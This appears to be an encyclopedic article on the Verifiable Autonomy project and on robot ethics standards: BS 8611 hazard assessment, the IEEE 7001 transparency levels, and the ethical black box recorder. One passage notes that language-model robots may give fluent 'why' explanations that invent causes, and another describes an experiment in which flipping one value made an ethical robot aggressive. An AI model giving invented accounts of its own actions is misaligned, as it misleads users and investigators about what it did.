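# The Verifiable Autonomy project and robot ethics standards: BS 8611, IEEE 7001 and the ethical black box

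## The Verifiable Autonomy project and the BS 8611 guide to ethical robot design

Verifiable Autonomy was a British research project, begun in 2014, on how to prove mathematically what an autonomous system will decide to do. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and care robots, are machines or programs that make decisions themselves in response to their inputs, with varying human involvement. Some of the project's members also helped write standards for robots or argued for new ways to govern them. The earliest of these standards is BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in April 2016.

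### The project and its aims

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funding body, funded the Verifiable Autonomy project. According to the University of Liverpool's project page, it brought together computer scientists at Liverpool, control engineers at the University of Sheffield and roboticists at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. Michael Fisher led the work at Liverpool, the lead university, Sandor Veres at Sheffield and Alan Winfield at Bristol. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist in Fisher's department, was one of five other researchers. Fisher's own list on the University of Liverpool site, *Projects*, gives the project's dates as 2014 to 2018, while his staff profile there, *Michael Fisher*, gives the Liverpool grant's dates as September 2014 to March 2019.

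In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a course abstract, Fisher put the central question as "how can we be sure what such a system will decide to do". The question concerns the system's decisions, and so its reasons as well as its movements. Fisher (2015) made the point more sharply in a project talk of the same name, arguing that it is not enough for a machine to choose for itself, because people also need to know why it chose. The project therefore worked with rational agents, which are decision-making programs with explicit beliefs, goals and reasons that an engineer can inspect.

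Formal verification is mathematical analysis showing whether a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. In model checking, one form of formal verification, software checks the requirement against every possible execution of the system or its model. Suppose the requirement is that a care robot never decides to leave the room while it believes that its user has fallen. A tester could try a few hundred falls, whereas a model checker goes through every sequence of beliefs and choices that the agent program allows, and either finds none that breaks the rule or produces one that does. Validation concerns whether the system does what its users and society need, rather than what its specification says. The care robot could pass the model check and still fail validation because it frightens its user by standing over her all night.

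Fisher's group could already model-check agent programs when the project began, having worked on this in an earlier EPSRC project, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*. The new project aimed to extend the method to requirements that involve probability and real time, and to systems that learn. Such systems are hard to verify because a proof about their old behaviour may not hold for their new behaviour. Another stated objective was to investigate which high-level ethical or legal requirements "we actually want to verify".

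UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes Bristol's share of the work as building robots that can behave ethically. Each robot carried a simulation of itself, its surroundings and the other agents nearby, and used it to predict the consequences of an action before choosing. The results made Winfield less confident about the idea. Winfield's 2018 blog post *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* describes an experiment in which Dieter Vanderelst, one of the project's researchers, used two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a human. Reversing the sign of a single calculated value turned the helpful robot into an aggressive one, and a hacker or an unscrupulous manufacturer could do the same. Winfield concluded that responsibility for a robot's behaviour must always lie with human beings, which makes it important to govern the people who design and sell robots,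 and standards are one way to do so.

### Standards, guides and compliance

A technical standard is a published, agreed way of doing, making or measuring something. The International Organization for Standardization alone listed 22,482 standards at the time of Winfield's *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019). Winfield argues that every standard embodies some ethical principle, even if only that products should do no harm. He uses the term "explicit ethical standard" only for standards that address clearly articulated ethical concerns and try to remove, reduce or at least highlight them.

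Most standards are voluntary, so manufacturers have no legal duty to follow them unless a government or regulator adds one. Winfield lists four ways a voluntary standard can still gain force: licensing authorities can require compliance before a system can operate, companies can use compliance to attract customers, professional bodies can press their members to adopt the standard, and governments can write it into procurement contracts.

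All four work best when there is something definite to comply with. A specification provides this by setting out requirements, and a manufacturer who meets them can claim to comply. BS 8611 is a guide, which offers recommendations. MachineBuilding.net's clause-by-clause review, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reports that the foreword rules out quoting the document as a specification or code of practice, or claiming compliance with it. The drafters seem to have moved in this direction late in the process. In the consultation draft, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, the sixth clause is headed "Ethics-related system design requirements"; in the published guide of 2016, the last word is "recommendations". Even Winfield, who had helped to draft the guide, wrote of "compliance" with BS 8611 in that same 2018 post.

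### Who wrote BS 8611

The guide came out about halfway through Verifiable Autonomy, but the dates suggest that it grew out of earlier work rather than the project. In 2010 Winfield co-organised a workshop for EPSRC and its sister council for the arts and humanities, where participants drafted five Principles of Robotics. One is that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents; another is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. According to *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, UWE Bristol's own statement of the impact of this research, the principles prompted BSI to form the working group that drafted BS 8611. By his own account, Winfield was invited to join that group in 2011, three years before Verifiable Autonomy started.

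Winfield's evidence to a parliamentary committee in May 2016, *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, fits this history. Writing a month after the guide was published, Winfield credits it to a BSI technical subcommittee and mentions Verifiable Autonomy separately, as an example of current research on verifying systems that learn. BSI's announcement, *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, describes a collaboration among engineers, safety experts, scientists, ethicists and philosophers. Winfield was thus one member of a drafting group, though one whose earlier work had helped create the group.

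Fisher's connection is looser. On the University of Manchester's *Committees* page, he lists membership of BSI's robotics committee and describes himself as "particularly involved" in BS 8611, but gives no dates. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2014), a paper from his group, enabled the grant for Verifiable Autonomy and is cited in BS 8611, according to Manchester's entry for the paper in the 2021 national research assessment. The guide and the project therefore share people and one piece of earlier research, which is a weaker link than if one had produced the other.

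### Ethical hazards and how to assess them

BS 8611 borrows its structure from safety engineering. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Physical dangers count too, since a machine that might crush someone also causes fear and stress, but BSI leaves the details of those dangers to existing safety standards, such as ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Accident Investigation* that ISO 13482 deals with hazards such as battery charging and robot motion but not with ethical ones, and that it does not cover robot toys.

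An ethical risk assessment has the same three stages as an ordinary one. The assessors identify what might cause harm, judge how likely and how acceptable that harm is, and decide how to reduce it. The guide's main aid is Table 1, which fills four pages and in the 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include loss of trust, deception, invasion of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. Each row gives a hazard, a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way of checking that the mitigation works. For example, for the hazard that a robot trusts a human inappropriately, the risk is malign or inadequate human control, the mitigation is a model of appropriate control, and the suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance.

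The guide gives two criteria for acceptable ethical risk. Designers should make ethical risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar phrase in British safety work, and a robot should in general pose no higher ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. The second criterion is useful for a machine that takes over someone's job, but less so for a talking toy, which has no obvious human counterpart.

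Clause 7, on verification and validation, comes closest to the concerns of Fisher and Dennis. Its methods include software verification, user trials and legal assessment. According to the clause, autonomous systems are prone to do the unexpected, so assessors need to consider why a system makes a decision as well as what it does. The clause also raises the option of a separate "ethical verification system" that would monitor the robot's actions independently of its main controller.

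### RoboTED, a worked example

The fullest published illustration of the method is *RoboTed*, a conference paper in which Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed a smart teddy bear they had invented. RoboTED connects to the internet by Wi-Fi, holds conversations through a chatbot hosted on remote servers, has cameras in its eyes, and shuffles or crawls on motorised limbs. It recognises its owner, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also has a child-minder function that lets parents watch, listen and speak remotely. The work came from a later EPSRC project, RoboTIPS, not from Verifiable Autonomy.

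The table lists the physical, psychological, and privacy and security hazards, with the risk level Winfield and Winkle assigned to each and the change they recommended.

| Hazard | Risk level | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trips over the crawling bear | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheats | Medium | Use consumer rechargeable batteries, not high-risk lithium-ion ones |
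| Child plays obsessively and neglects family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| Child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal child-minder mode; use the parents' own voices in it |
| Parents come to rely on the child-minder function | High | Remove the function |
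| Child finds the bear uncannily lifelike and frightening | Low | Use a cartoon voice; try the bear out with children early |
| Hackers take over sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
| Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately after use, with measures that auditors can check |
| Investigators cannot reconstruct an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |

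Three environmental hazards, all medium, complete the list: unsustainable materials, a bear that nobody can repair, and one that nobody can recycle.

Some of these changes are cheap, like the crawling noise, but the assessment also removes the child-minder function, which a manufacturer might well advertise on the box. Winfield and Winkle worry about the child as well as the parents. She might confide in the bear, believing that nobody else can hear, while her parents are listening. Or, when they aren't listening, she might tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say face to face. Signalling the mode clearly would reduce this confusion, but removing the function would end it and make the signal unnecessary.

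The data logger shows how mitigations can conflict. A recorder inside a child's toy is a privacy hazard, and the same assessment calls for the prompt deletion of personal data. Winfield and Winkle's solution is to store the log only on the bear and keep only the last few hours. The logger is the "ethical black box" that Winfield had proposed for robots in general, and the same bear was later used to try out the IEEE 7001 transparency standard.

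The case for the logger rests on a hazard missing from BS 8611, lack of transparency. It is one of five that Winfield and Winkle had to add to the guide's list, along with weak security, the uncanny effect, difficulty of repair and difficulty of recycling. They call the list an excellent starting point but not an exhaustive one. They also grant that the process is subjective and that no agreed measures exist for hazards such as over-trust. They therefore recommend that design teams consult psychologists and a wide range of users, and repeat the assessment as the product develops. The high, medium and low ratings are two researchers' judgements about an imaginary product, so nobody had to give up sales to accept them.

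### The 2023 revision and the guide in use

BSI replaced the 2016 guide with a second edition on 27 March 2023. In its proposal for the revision, *Robots and robotic devices*, BSI said it was revising the guide because new types of robot had brought new ethical issues. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) lists changes to three parts: Table 1; Clause 5, which in the first edition contained ethical guidelines and advice on engaging the public; and Clause 7, on verification and validation. The changes were meant to help users identify ethical risks better. The document remained a guide. BSI cautioned in the proposal that the suggested mitigations might not be sufficient in every scenario, and the new edition's scope clause offers guidance on addressing hazards "where possible".

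BS 8611's coverage of environmental harm may move to a separate guide. BSI has proposed a *Guide to the Sustainable Design and Application of Robotic Systems* on the grounds that sustainability is too large a subject to remain within BS 8611, and Fisher chairs the committee developing it. As of January 2026, BSI's page for the committee responsible, *AMT/10/1*, showed no edition of BS 8611 later than 2023.

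There is little evidence that companies use the guide. UWE's impact statement, written to demonstrate the practical influence of Winfield's research, names no manufacturer that had carried out a BS 8611 assessment. Researchers have used the guide, though. For *EHAZOP* (2024), Menon, Rainer and colleagues held a workshop on Ari, a humanoid assistive robot, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. They adapted a safety engineering technique in which participants apply guide words such as "more", "late" or "opposite" to each function of a machine and ask what would happen if it departed from the user's expectations in that way. One of Ari's functions was to detect that its user might be lonely and offer a video call with a relative.

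For that function the participants found eleven ethical hazards, nine of which matched entries in BS 8611. In the first of the two new hazards, Ari might wrongly infer that the user was lonely, and the user might come to believe the robot over her own feelings. In the second, the user might come to associate company with feeling bad, because Ari offers company as a remedy for a bad mood. The result suggests that the guide covers ethical hazards fairly well, but the test was small. The five participants were the paper's own authors, and they ran short of time. Menon and colleagues value BS 8611 as one of the few comprehensive lists of ethical hazards, but they find that it and similar standards lack a technique for carrying out the analysis.

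### A map without requirements?

A more basic objection is that BS 8611 describes the ethical problems of robots without stating which requirements a robot must meet. This is a particular problem for verification, because a model checker needs a precisely stated requirement, and "avoid deception" is not one. BS 8611 acknowledges in Clause 7 that an assessment needs a precise ethical specification of the robot, that this may be hard to obtain, and that validating the same robot with different users could well produce different outcomes. The reviewer at MachineBuilding.net thought the guide was groundbreaking but found that in places it felt more like a draft than a published standard.

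The reply is that requirements should come from the assessment, not the guide. RoboTED illustrates this reasonably well. Winfield and Winkle turned the broad hazard of deception into a rule that the bear never says things like "I like you", and the problem of investigating accidents into a recorder that stores the last few hours of data locally, on the bear. An engineer can test for both, though proving that a conversational chatbot meets the first would be very hard. No committee could have written these rules in advance for every robot, and neither would be useful for a welding arm.

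Rules that apply to all robots can miss some harms. China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development at the end of November 2026. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for robots to carry easily identifiable markers of their status and forbid robots to conceal their non-human attributes. These requirements are much easier to check than anything in BS 8611. But a teddy bear clearly labelled "robot" could presumably satisfy the marker rule and still lead a four-year-old to believe that it loves her. A hazard assessment is more likely to catch this, provided the assessors look for it.

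The reply is weakest on that proviso. Under BS 8611 the manufacturer chooses the assessors, rates the risks and decides which mitigations are practicable, and the guide gives no outsider the right to see the result. Even willing companies may struggle to assess the risks properly. The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a white paper that Winfield co-wrote, presents design reviews as the natural place for ethical risk assessment, but a footnote adds that, in at least one author's experience, such reviews rarely leave space or time for that kind of reflection. Winfield's four routes to giving a voluntary standard force don't work easily here either, since a licensing authority can hardly demand compliance with a document whose foreword rules out claims of compliance. The authority, or a hospital buying care robots, could still demand to see the assessment.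 Winfield has urged companies to go further and publish their assessments as case studies.

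## The IEEE 7001 standard for transparency of autonomous systems

IEEE 7001 specifies how much various people must be able to find out about why an autonomous system behaved as it did. Unlike with BS 8611, a manufacturer can claim to comply with it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. Winfield chaired the working group that wrote it, and Dennis is one of its listed authors.

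### The IEEE Global Initiative

In early 2016 IEEE's standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, set up the Global Initiative, an international programme on the ethics of such systems. More than a hundred people joined its committees, including engineers, philosophers, lawyers and diplomats. The initiative's first publication, *Ethically Aligned Design* (IEEE, 2016), came out on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2016) recalls that the committees met mostly by phone and worked to a very demanding timetable.

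One goal of the initiative was to propose subjects for new IEEE standards. By that December IEEE had approved three projects: P7000, on a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design; P7001, on transparency; and P7002, on data privacy. These began the 7000 series, which later grew to cover subjects such as algorithmic bias and fail-safe design.

P7001 grew from a recommendation in the draft's chapter on general principles, which called for standards describing "measurable, testable levels of transparency". The abstract of the published standard also uses this phrase. The chapter names five groups of people who need transparency, and suggests a "why-did-you-do-that button" for users of care robots and secure storage like a flight recorder's for accident investigators. P7001 includes all of these. The official record of the standard (IEEE, 2022) dates the project's approval to 7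 December 2016, six days before the recommendation was published, so the two evidently proceeded in parallel.

### What Winfield, Dennis and Fisher did

Winfield co-chaired the committee that wrote the general principles and the one that helped members prepare proposals for standards, so he helped both to make the recommendation and to carry it out. Dennis sat on the initiative's committee on personal data. She is one of 21 authors listed on the published standard, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), and one of 13 listed on the fullest public explanation of it, Winfield, Booth and colleagues' *IEEE P7001* (2021). In a funding note to that paper, Winfield and colleagues credit the Verifiable Autonomy grant and several later grants for the work of both Dennis and Winfield. This is a firmer link to the project than any for BS 8611,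 though the project was one of several funders.

Fisher is not on either author list or any of the eight committees that wrote the chapters of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and he has no documented role in P7001. Some of his research is indirectly linked to the standard. For the requirement that a robot explain its last action, Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on such a function by Fisher, Dennis and three others.

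Fisher contributed to the 7000 series through work on what happens when an autonomous system fails. On his University of Manchester page, he describes himself as involved in IEEE's work on fail-safe design and lists the resulting standard, IEEE 7009, which was published in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). He also co-wrote *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* with Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022). Wallace's *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* counts IEEE 7009 among the Global Initiative's standards, so Fisher took part in that programme. Danit Gal, then at Peking University, chaired the project at its start, according to IP-Watch (2017).

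### Transparency to whom?

In P7001, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from the system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions or decisions, and presented to the stakeholder in a meaningful form and at a suitable level of detail. A complete sensor log could meet all these conditions for an accident investigator but fail the last for a patient in a care home. Because the information can come from designers, a manual or a record of design decisions can count, as can the system's own output. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use, defined as how far they can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

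The standard applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems. According to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a catalogue entry that reproduces the published scope, it covers systems that use machine learning and the data sets used to train them. It does not cover how transparent one system is to another.

Two of the five stakeholder groups, users and the general public (including bystanders), are non-experts. Users need to predict what a machine will do, while members of the public need at least to know that it is a machine. Level 1 for the public therefore follows the computer scientist Toby Walsh's 2016 proposal that an autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects.

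The other three groups are experts. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker verified and validated the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code and everything else needed to repeat the tests. Accident investigators need a record of events. Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information the other groups receive, but also need to know how the company conducts itself, such as whether its quality management is certified. At level 2 for lawyers, the company must have done an ethical risk assessment that it can share with them. A company that aims for this level partly offsets the secrecy that BS 8611 allows.

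### The scale from 0 to 5

For each group, the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most achievable. Each level is a yes-or-no test of whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The working group chose to set targets beyond existing practice rather than base the levels on it. Level 1 generally describes what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add, while some higher levels depended on continuing research. The working group considered likely near-term advances but left out artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness.

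The table gives the levels for users and accident investigators, as Winfield and colleagues abridged them from the draft for robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual describing the robot's behaviour in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation as the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
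| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action in text or speech | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers for visualising the log as well |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. A designer may give users the simulation instead of the manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative.

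The final wording may differ from this abridged draft, and appears to in one respect. The draft left level 5 for users undefined, but the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an account of the published standard, describes five levels for every group. The recording requirements seem to have changed less. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a later draft for the European Commission's research service and found the same main elements: time-stamped data, standard formats, and a record of inputs, outputs and decisions.

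### Assessing a toy and specifying a cleaner

P7001 has two procedures: a System Transparency Assessment, which scores an existing system, and a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels a future system must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, the imaginary teddy bear from the BS 8611 example, and assume that its makers have fitted the recommended data logger.

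The specification example uses a fictional company, nextVac, which makes household robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company first visits these sites and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, uses it in a first product design, and carries out an ethical risk assessment of that design under BS 8611. It repeats the cycle until the product is feasible and meets the ethical and transparency needs.

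| Group | RoboTED: level reached and evidence | nextVac: level required and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents covering risks, hacking and data deletion; an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance; a visual guide for operators and managers. Levels 3 and 4 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds |
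| General public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes | 1 and 2: it is visibly a machine, shows where its sensors are, and comes with public information on what it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2: certified under the European standard for electric toys; descriptions of the system and its validation are available | 3: certified as safe, with the same kinds of description plus a simulation of the robot |
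| Accident investigators | 2: a data logger | 3: a logger that also records high-level decisions. Levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment is available | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three |

The nextVac example is the more persuasive one, because the company has to say why it does not need the higher levels. If it later gave the cleaner a learning system, its reason for not logging the causes of decisions would no longer hold, and a buyer could point this out. One part of the example would have been hard to meet, because Level 3 for investigators requires a log in an existing standard format and, as Winfield and colleagues note, robots in general had no such standard in 2021.

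Assessing RoboTED requires judgement, even though the test is yes-or-no. Walsh's rule would require a machine to identify itself at the start of any interaction, but the bear does so only when it is switched on or wakes. A visiting child who picked it up ten minutes later would not hear the message. Winfield and colleagues award level 1, but a stricter assessor might not.

### Weak points and the authors' replies

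Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues expect practically every robot to come with the kind of manual that level 1 requires for users, so nearly every robot on sale would already comply. They accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and say that the correct description gives the result for each group. They think the right levels depend on the harm a system could do, which an ethical risk assessment should establish, and that the minimum might be enough for some limited and harmless uses. This is a sensible way to read a result, but it does not prevent a company from advertising the bare claim, which would most easily mislead customers who have never heard of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues note that their paper represents their own views and not necessarily those of the working group or IEEE.

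Some of the higher levels required techniques that were not ready in 2021. Winfield and colleagues give as examples the "why" and "what if" functions and the stronger forms of verification for systems that learn. They argue that an assessment is still worthwhile, especially if it exposes gaps in a learning system's transparency. This is a good defence of using the scale to measure transparency but a weaker one of using it to set requirements, because designers cannot build to a level that nobody knows how to reach, and the standard gives no advice on how to do it. Soler Garrido and colleagues add that terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" are too vague for assessors to apply consistently, and that it may not be obvious how to test the highest levels.

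Language models have since made it much easier to build a robot that answers "why" questions fluently, but its answers may not describe what actually caused its actions. An invented reason would fail P7001's definition of transparency, which requires honest information about causes, yet a tester who checked only that the robot had a "why" function could easily miss this. The working group debated a version of this problem, which was whether a system should interpret events in its explanations, since interpretation can introduce errors or bias that a plain log would not. The rational agents studied in Verifiable Autonomy have an advantage here because they can report the beliefs and goals that led to a choice.

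Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which explanation tools led data scientists to become over-confident in a model. If specialists are prone to this, children and hospital patients presumably are too. Winfield and colleagues raise the danger as a question and offer no specific remedy. P7001 is meant to help users calibrate their confidence as well as build it, but its levels measure the information available to people, not what they come to believe.

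Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about its owner, and secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers. The authors would use ethical risk assessment to choose levels of transparency and tie the results to existing information security standards. A medical system, for example, can disclose that it encrypts patients' records, and let someone check that it does, without disclosing the records. The nextVac cleaner avoids part of the conflict by logging no personal data, but a toy whose cameras recognise a child's face can hardly do the same.

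### Use since publication

There is little public evidence that manufacturers use IEEE 7001, although it is free to read. The clearest documented use is an experiment at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*. In a laboratory made to look like a hardware store, 146 participants asked a humanlike robot for advice on drills, opened a customer account and discussed a mould remover, while a wristband recorded signals such as skin temperature. For the 21 participants in the "transparency" condition, the researchers put up extra explanatory signs based on IEEE 7001.

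The experiment shows that researchers can turn part of the standard into something physical, but it is a weak test. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared set, so the robot made no conversational decisions of its own to explain. The published result is a data set on people's emotional reactions to robots, and it does not show whether the standard's levels help anyone understand one. The use of the standard was not fully independent either, because Oskar von Stryk, one of the researchers, is also a listed author of the standard.

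In the most detailed outside evaluation, Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the draft standard, P7001, with the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. They scored how well the draft covered each relevant article, with 1 meaning complete coverage in ideal detail. It scored 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. The transparency score is less damning than it looks, because the Act's article is largely about what instructions for use must contain, whereas P7001 is mainly about explaining behaviour. On oversight, the draft did more to help people understand a system than to help them intervene in it. The reviewers recommended that European standards bodies look for ways to reuse the material on record-keeping, which included the flight-recorder idea.

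The same reviewers, however, expected Europe to rely mostly on standards from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, because agreements for adopting those already exist. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* reported in February 2026 that work on standards for the AI Act had accelerated but was still under way. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey from July 2026, still cites IEEE 7001, along with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

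Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether people applied it to real systems and whether others developed versions of it for particular fields, such as driverless cars or healthcare. As of December 2025, IEEE listed no active projects for the working group. By contrast, IEEE approved 7009.1, a follow-on to the fail-safe standard, in November 2024, four months after publishing the original. IEEE makes a standard inactive if it is not revised within ten years, so 7001 must be revised by about the end of 2031 to stay active.

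## The ethical black box for investigating robot accidents

An ethical black box is a recorder that logs a robot's sensor data, actions and decisions so that investigators can work out what happened in an accident. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots and autonomous systems should carry one, much as airliners carry flight data recorders. Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, was not a member of Verifiable Autonomy, but the paper acknowledges partial funding from one of the project's grants. Development then passed to RoboTIPS, the EPSRC project that also produced the teddy bear assessment. RoboTIPS began in March 2019 and was funded through Jirotka's EPSRC fellowship.

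### The argument for a recorder

Winfield and Jirotka argue that a log of what a robot sensed, and of its internal state, is critical to discovering how and why the robot caused an accident. Accountability depends on discovering this, and they think the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. Winfield (2017) wrote in *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, a blog post about the paper, that proper investigation would be impossible without such a device. The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit the recorder, since its proposers consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one.

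The argument assumes that accidents will happen. *Robot Accident Investigation* defends this assumption for social robots, meaning robots that work among people. Factory robots mostly operate inside safety cages with trained staff, whereas a care robot shares a cluttered home with someone who may be frail and untrained. Social robots can also cause a wider range of harms, because users can be deceived by them or come to rely on them too much. An American government institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but there is little data on robots outside factories and operating theatres. This makes the number of accidents much harder to predict than the fact that some will happen.

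The claim about trust has mixed support. Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues (2024), in *I can do anything with my AV data*, surveyed 317 people in Britain about recorders in self-driving cars. While 86% said that trust depended on being able to determine the cause of an incident, only 50% agreed that recorders would increase trust. People may want accidents explained without feeling much reassured by recorders.

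The ethical black box is modelled on the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft began carrying in 1958. Modern flight recorders log more than 1,000 parameters and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours. Cars have a simpler equivalent, the event data recorder, which may keep as little as 30 seconds. In aviation, investigators may use the data they collect to improve safety, but nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Winfield and Jirotka want their recorder to help establish responsibility as well. The public seems to want this too, since 82% of Pattinson and colleagues' respondents thought that lawyers for the people in an accident should have the car's data. But establishing responsibility conflicts with learning from accidents, because a manufacturer that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible.

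For robots that reason about ethics, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also store the sequence of internal states in that reasoning, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made the wrong choice. This would suit the rational agents of Verifiable Autonomy, whose explicit beliefs and goals can be recorded. The standard that RoboTIPS later drafted requires the recorder to store much less.

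### The draft standard of 2022

RoboTIPS first built model recorders for small robots, including the e-puck and MIRO. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft open standard, which anyone may read and implement for free, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The standard specifies a software module that runs either in the robot's controller or separately over a network connection. Winfield described this version (0.1) as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and invited comments, in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

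The robot's sensors, actuators (motors and other moving parts) and decision-making software send data to the recorder. The recorder sends nothing back, so it cannot affect how the robot operates.

The recorder stores three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record is an index that gives the number of robot records in storage and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. All other records are "robot data" and describe what the robot sensed, did and decided. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the record's contents and used to detect errors.

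The recorder writes robot data records in order until its storage is full, then overwrites the oldest, so it always holds the most recent ones. Because different data need different sampling rates, the draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The recorder logs a user's commands and the robot's replies whenever they occur.

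One field stores the robot's decision about its next action as a four-digit code, followed by a reason in words. The manufacturer or operator chooses what each code means. The draft gives a sample record, timestamped 16:40:20 on 20 April 2022, from a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors.

| Entry | Value | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Battery level | 255 | The robot had power |
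| Left wheel angle | −175.54 | The left wheel's actual position |
| Right wheel angle | 102.09 | The right wheel's actual position |
| Infrared sensors 1 to 5, and 8 | 0.05 each | Nothing distinctive near these sensors |
| Infrared sensor 6 | 0.23 | A much higher reading |
| Infrared sensor 7 | 0.15 | A higher reading |
| Decision and reason | 0020, "obstacle detected" | The robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right |
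| Wi-Fi | 1:255 | The robot had a good connection |

With this record, an investigator can check the robot's logged reason against its sensor readings. Sensors 6 and 7 read differently from the rest, as they would if they faced the obstacle. If the robot had logged "obstacle detected" while all eight sensors read 0.05, the investigator would suspect the software.

The sample omits some data an investigator would want. It gives the wheels' actual positions but not the positions the controller commanded, although the draft has a field for these. Without both, an investigator couldn't tell whether the controller sent a bad command or a motor failed to carry out a good one. The sample also omits the time on the robot's own clock, which the draft requires in case that clock and the recorder's differ.

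The draft's example of an index lists 400 robot records, which would last 13 minutes and 20 seconds at one record every two seconds. If the robot also stored a camera image every ten seconds, they would last only about 11 minutes. An elderly person who falls at home may lie on the floor for hours before anyone comes, and by then a robot that was still switched on would have overwritten its record of the fall. A full day at the two-second rate needs 43,200 records. The figure of 400 is only an illustration, and storage is cheap, but the draft sets no minimum capacity and has no provision for freezing the log after an accident.

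### Gaps in the draft

The decision field is optional, as is nearly every other field in a robot data record. Some of this flexibility is justified, because a robot without a gyroscope cannot log gyroscope readings. But Winfield and colleagues themselves describe decision-making as one of the three main subsystems of every intelligent robot. A recorder that omitted decisions would comply with the draft but would not meet the higher levels that IEEE 7001 sets for accident investigators.

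The draft also has a security gap. It defines the ethical black box as a system for "securely recording" data, but specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, with the exact method still to be chosen. Such a checksum detects accidental damage, such as that from a failing memory chip, but not tampering, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would make tampering harder, except for whoever held the signing key, which could well be the manufacturer. The draft also contains an easily corrected error, in that it calls for a 64-bit checksum but allots it eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.

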